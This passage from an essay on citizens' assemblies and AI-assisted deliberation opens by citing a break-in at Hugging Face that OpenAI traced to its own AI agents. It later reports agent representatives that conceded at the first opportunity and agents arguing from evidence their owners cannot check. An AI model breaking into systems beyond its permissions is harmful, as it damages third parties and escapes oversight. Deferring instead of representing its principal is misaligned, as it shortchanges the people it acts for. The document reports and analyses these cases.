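The Hugging Face break-in shows how this could work. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within days of the site's announcement, too soon for an assembly to meet. But a year earlier, citizens could have set rules for when a company must shut down all its agents and whom it must tell. Another group of citizens could now be checking whether OpenAI followed those rules.

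This division answers much of the objection that AI is too complicated for the public. Juries, for example, decide cases involving DNA evidence without knowing how to sequence DNA. Part of the objection remains, because values and facts are hard to separate when experts disagree about the facts. An assembly might decide that a 1% risk of extinction is too high, but it would still have to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic put the risk from AI well below 1% and the median concerned participant put it far above. Elected politicians also have to choose between such estimates, usually with less time to think about it.

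The speed of AI development makes some kinds of public participation harder than others. A company that releases a new model every few weeks can't hold a public assembly about each one. But Anthropic used public input in a product within months, and a rule about acceptable risk doesn't need to change with every release.

Competition between countries is the hardest objection to letting voters decide whether to stop developing AGI. If Americans voted to stop and China continued, they might give up the benefits of AGI without avoiding its dangers. But voters can weigh that risk as well as a president can, and they could vote against stopping alone, so competition doesn't justify keeping the question from them. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents wanted the government to make competing with China a priority, so many would apparently weigh competition differently from their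 leaders. Pollsters could ask whether people would still want a slowdown if other countries refused to join.

Sponsors can also set the agenda. Anthropic's experiment limited this somewhat, because the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own and the team published its data, but neither step gave anyone a way to object to the whole project. In Britain, 99 participants in an Edinburgh event recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI with its own resources, which would depend less on companies. The recommendation was predictable, because most of the participants came from government, health, finance and universities, and a professor of democratic innovation had designed the event.

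Researchers prefer to consult the public only once AI systems exist, which fits the programmes companies have run so far. Consulting people this late also limits what those programmes could have changed. The one documented change to a product was about how a finished chatbot should treat disabled users.

### AI as chair, summariser and representative

AI might answer some of these objections by making participation faster and cheaper. Software already chairs Stanford's discussions, but people may not want to attend discussions run this way. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this with 1,850 Germans from an online panel.

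Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as checking facts, summarising arguments or spotting disruption. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were done by AI and the other three by people. Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. These negative effects were smaller among those who saw AI as beneficial or human-like, and larger among those who saw it as risky.

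For a discussion about AI, that last result is a serious problem. Suppose half the population is worried about AI and half is relaxed. If an AI chair puts off some of the worried, so that 6% of them accept an invitation and 10% of the relaxed do, the relaxed will make up

10 / (10 + 6) ≈ 63%

of the room. (The acceptance rates are invented.) Matching the group to the population by age and education wouldn't fix this. Organisers would have to ask about attitudes to AI beforehand and balance those too.

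The experiment measured reactions to a short description, and people may change their minds after using a good system. Everyone read about both human and AI organisers, which may have made the difference look larger than it would be for someone invited to a single event.

A further step is to have AI agents take part on people's behalf, which Prabhu's team at Google DeepMind tested in its 2026 study. The finding that agents close 68% of the gap in satisfaction comes from one questionnaire. When participants compared the three processes directly on a ten-point scale, they gave 6.1 to a single AI that wrote the policy after interviewing them, 6.9 to the agents and 7.6 to speaking for themselves. On that measure the agents closed only

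(6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 53%

of the gap.

"Speaking for themselves" also meant an unusual kind of text discussion, in which each participant deliberated with four AI agents and no other people. Participants split evenly when asked how this would compare with a discussion among humans, but they had just tried the discussion with agents and had to imagine the one with humans.

The agents' behaviour gives more reason for caution. When asked to write a policy in free text, they agreed at the first opportunity every time, and they disagreed only when the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide. In nearly 6,000 simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence if they spoke later or if they were built on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on which company's product represents them. One participant felt that their agent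 had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system.

People who took part directly also changed their own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 with an agent. The difference is small, but if deliberation is meant to help citizens think a question through, a method in which they do less of the thinking needs other advantages to compensate.

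An AI agent could argue for its owner's priorities using secret or highly technical material that ordinary citizens can't see or understand, such as a company's confidential safety tests. The owner would then have to trust the agent's judgement without seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky raised this problem about AI tools in 2012, when he pointed out that people can't check advice they don't understand.

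Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that there is no single "will of the people" for software to find, because every summary depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. The cut-off of 95 ideas in Anthropic's experiment was one such choice. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use AI summaries to show where members of a society agree and differ, but never to make binding decisions or to justify decisions that leaders have already made.

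This fits with Lazar and Pascal's demand for control, because citizens can use an AI summary to prepare for a vote as long as people still cast the votes and someone is required to carry out the result.
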